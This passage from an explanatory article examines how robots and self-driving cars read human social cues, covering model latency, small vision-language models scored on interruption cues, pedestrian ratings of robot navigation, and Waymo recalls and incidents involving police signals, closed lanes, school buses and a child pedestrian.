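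| Time per response | Control updates during that time | Distance walked when the response arrives | Distance walked when the next response replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1 | 0.14 m | 0.28 m |
| 0.3 seconds | 3 | 0.42 m | 0.84 m |
| 0.66 seconds | 6 or 7 | 0.92 m | 1.84 m |
| 1 second | 10 | 1.4 m | 2.8 m |
| 3 seconds | 30 | 4.2 m | 8.4 m |

The 0.66-second figure is for MAction-SocialNav, a small model built for this purpose that processes 1.524 images a second. The nurse's half step took half a second, so it is over before the model responds. During a three-second delay, someone four metres away could walk right up to the robot.

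The delay matters less for social meaning that lasts. Two people in conversation will probably still be talking three seconds later, and a queue may last for minutes, but a wave that means "go ahead" needs a faster response. People also take time, and their deliberate judgements in the bottle experiments took more than 600 milliseconds. But they can start to react before they have finished judging and correct themselves as the movement continues.

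One remedy is to train a small, fast network to reproduce a large model's judgements about which parts of a scene matter, as in the systems Cai and colleagues describe. The small network can then run on the robot, but it can learn to recognise brief gestures only if the large model recognises them.

### Who wants to talk to the robot

A robot at an information desk has to notice when someone is waiting to speak to it. In *Lightweight Visual Reasoning for Socially-Aware Robots*, Galatolo, Cumbal and colleagues (2026) filmed ten people who needed information from a desk robot that was already talking to an actor playing another visitor. The researchers told participants they were not rushed, somewhat rushed or very rushed, then let them decide whether and how to interrupt.

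The researchers identified 188 moments in the recordings, such as someone waiting for a turn, approaching to interrupt, or signalling calmly or urgently that they wanted to speak. They wrote two questions for each moment, one about each visitor, for a total of 376. Each question came with a single still frame and four possible descriptions, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | Unmodified | With a second look at the image |
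|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 34.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 20.8% | 31.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5, 4 billion parameters | 20.7% | 25.5% |

A small added network lets the image encoder process the image a second time. After the language model has processed the image and the question together, the network sends the result back to the encoder. The result carries information about the question, which is meant to help the encoder pick out small cues.

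Random guessing on 376 questions would score between 21% and 29% about 19 times in 20, so the unmodified Gemma and LLaVA models did no better than chance. Qwen did better than chance but was still wrong about two thirds of the time. The second look also cut Qwen's speed from 4.24 images a second to 1.27 on a consumer graphics card. If Qwen processes one image at a time, a person walks about 1.1 metres before it responds, compared with 0.33 metres without the second look.

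The test is harder than the robot's real task in one respect, because a still frame can't show whether someone is approaching or standing. Some of the wrong options may also have been defensible, because the software drew them at random from descriptions of other moments. In one example, the choices include both a person who waits while the other asks a question and a person waiting for their turn. Galatolo and colleagues report no human score, so we don't know how many of the questions a person could answer from the same frame. The results show that these small models are not ready to run an information desk from stills, but not how larger models would do with video.

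### How people rate a moving robot

None of these scores measures how people feel about a robot that acts on a model's advice, but a few researchers have asked people who met one. In *Learning to Tune Like an Expert* (2025), a multimodal model interprets the scene and helps adjust the settings of a conventional planner, much as a human expert would. Pedestrians rated how safe they felt and how socially acceptable the robot's behaviour was, and both versions of the system scored higher than a comparison planner called DADWA.

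This is closer to ordinary use than any test with questions, because the robot's behaviour affected real people, who could respond to it. But the model could have helped just by recognising a busy place and choosing cautious settings, without interpreting anyone's movement. The researchers could test this by giving the model an outdated picture of the same place and seeing whether the ratings fell. Pedestrians and the robot's users also rated the robot's route differently. The researchers suggest that the experts whose settings the model imitated were thinking mainly of the user.

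Planners that don't use a language model can still differ greatly in how comfortable they make people. In *RLSLM* (2025), 30 people in virtual reality rated paths from three planners, including one that combined hand-written social rules with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The choice of planner accounted for about half the variation in comfort ratings. To show that a language model makes a robot more considerate, researchers therefore need to compare it with a good conventional planner.

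Viewpoint also affects how people judge a robot's movement. In *Point of View* (2026), participants watched identical robot paths from overhead, from close by and from further away, and their ratings of how sociable and how disturbing the robot was differed significantly between the views. A robot that nodded its head seemed more sociable from every view. Ratings of a path on a map are therefore a poor substitute for ratings by someone standing next to the robot.

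### Police officers and closed lanes

Driverless cars meet far more people than research robots do, and the best-documented failures to respond to human signals come from Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall over its cars' response to officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision. The car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

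The car had evidently responded to the gesture at first. A plausible explanation is that it stopped treating the instruction as valid once it could no longer detect the officer, whereas a human driver would keep waiting. If so, testing only whether a model can interpret a gesture would miss the fault. Detecting it would require a longer clip in which a lorry passes in front of the officer and the model has to decide whether the order to stop still applies.

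On the same day that Waymo finished the update, one of its cars encountered a different kind of police signal on a Californian freeway. Highway patrol officers were using their cars to hold back traffic while others cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how the driverless car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and officers closed the gap. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. The patrol cars' position and movement meant "stay behind us", which drivers are expected to understand without a sign. The Waymo's software may have classified the patrol cars as slow traffic, or it may have recognised the blockade and still looked for a way round.

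Waymo also reported eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country while it worked on a solution.

An earlier recall, in July 2026, shows that an official description may reveal little about the cause of a failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo said its cars drove into construction zones because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. This wording leaves open whether the failure was one of judgement, perception or both, and the two kinds of failure need different remedies.

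### Why the cars passed stopped school buses

The cause is much clearer for a fault involving school buses. In the United States, drivers must normally stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why some of its cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

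Waymo's software had a rule against holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could wrongly infer that the car was blocking the bus and move it out of the way. The car had apparently responded correctly at first, but the software then wrongly predicted what the bus was about to do and applied the wrong norm. A robot would make the same kind of mistake if it took the nurse's half step as a sign to hurry out of her way.

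Waymo changed the software so that it no longer puts the rule against blocking other vehicles ahead of the duty to stay stopped. This change should work even when the prediction is wrong. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025 and reported 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA, the regulator, opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. NHTSA has not yet established whether the remedy failed or the later incidents had another cause.

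### Incidents without a rate

The remedy may still have made incidents less frequent, even if most of them came after it. The faulty version had been in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, while nearly a year passed between the remedy and the new inquiry. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before and 30 in the twelve months after, for example, 60% would have happened after the remedy, but the monthly number would have fallen from 10 to 2.5. The real figures are not public. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the total is hidden in the regulator's filing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

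Even with the total, a failure rate requires the number of times a car met a stopped school bus:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{buses passed illegally}}{\text{stopped buses encountered}}$$

Twelve failures would be a rate of 1.2% over 1,000 encounters but 0.012% over 100,000. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give a rate for human drivers or for Waymo's vehicles.

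The number of failures is uncertain too. Citations leave some out, since the first incident Waymo identified didn't lead to one. School districts may find others. The one in Austin, Texas, reported 19 incidents, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* describes one in which a pupil was still in the road. A district that looks for violations will find more than one that doesn't, even if the cars behave the same way in both. In a letter to Waymo, NHTSA also asked about any alleged case of a car passing a bus that was only preparing to load passengers, so its count may include incidents that nobody has confirmed or that wouldn't lead to a citation.

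### A child between stopped cars

Sometimes there is hardly any movement to interpret before a person is in danger. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large sport utility vehicle. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 miles an hour, below the limit of 25. It braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

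At that speed a car covers about 7.6 metres a second, so a model that took one second to interpret her movement would have responded far too late. Cars were already queuing outside a school at half past eight in the morning, which was reason enough to expect a child to step out, regardless of how she moved. The investigators have not determined the cause, so it is too early to conclude that the car should have driven more slowly or that a careful human would have avoided her.

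### What the records leave open

Waymo's account of the school-bus fault describes software that predicts what other road users will do and weighs one rule against another. Many kinds of system could do this, and the account doesn't mention a language model. The incidents are therefore evidence of how hard it is to act on social meaning in traffic, but they don't show how well models such as Gemini or GPT-4o would do it. The systems described here that definitely use such a model, including VLM-Social-Nav, are research robots.

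Delivery robots share pavements with people, some of whom have little room to adapt to them. Galatolo and colleagues cite a 2023 field study of delivery robots and pedestrians in Pittsburgh when they argue that robots must respond to spontaneous behaviour. Keeping a fixed distance from people is not enough. If a robot stops at the top of a kerb ramp because a wheelchair user is approaching, it may be two metres away and still block that person's only way off the road. To move aside, it has to infer that the person is heading for the ramp and can't step up onto the pavement somewhere else.

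If companies released a log for each incident involving a car or delivery robot, investigators could distinguish between the possible causes. The log would need to show whether the system detected the person or signal, what it predicted the person would do, which rule it applied and when it acted. With a count of similar encounters that went well, investigators could also calculate how often each step fails.
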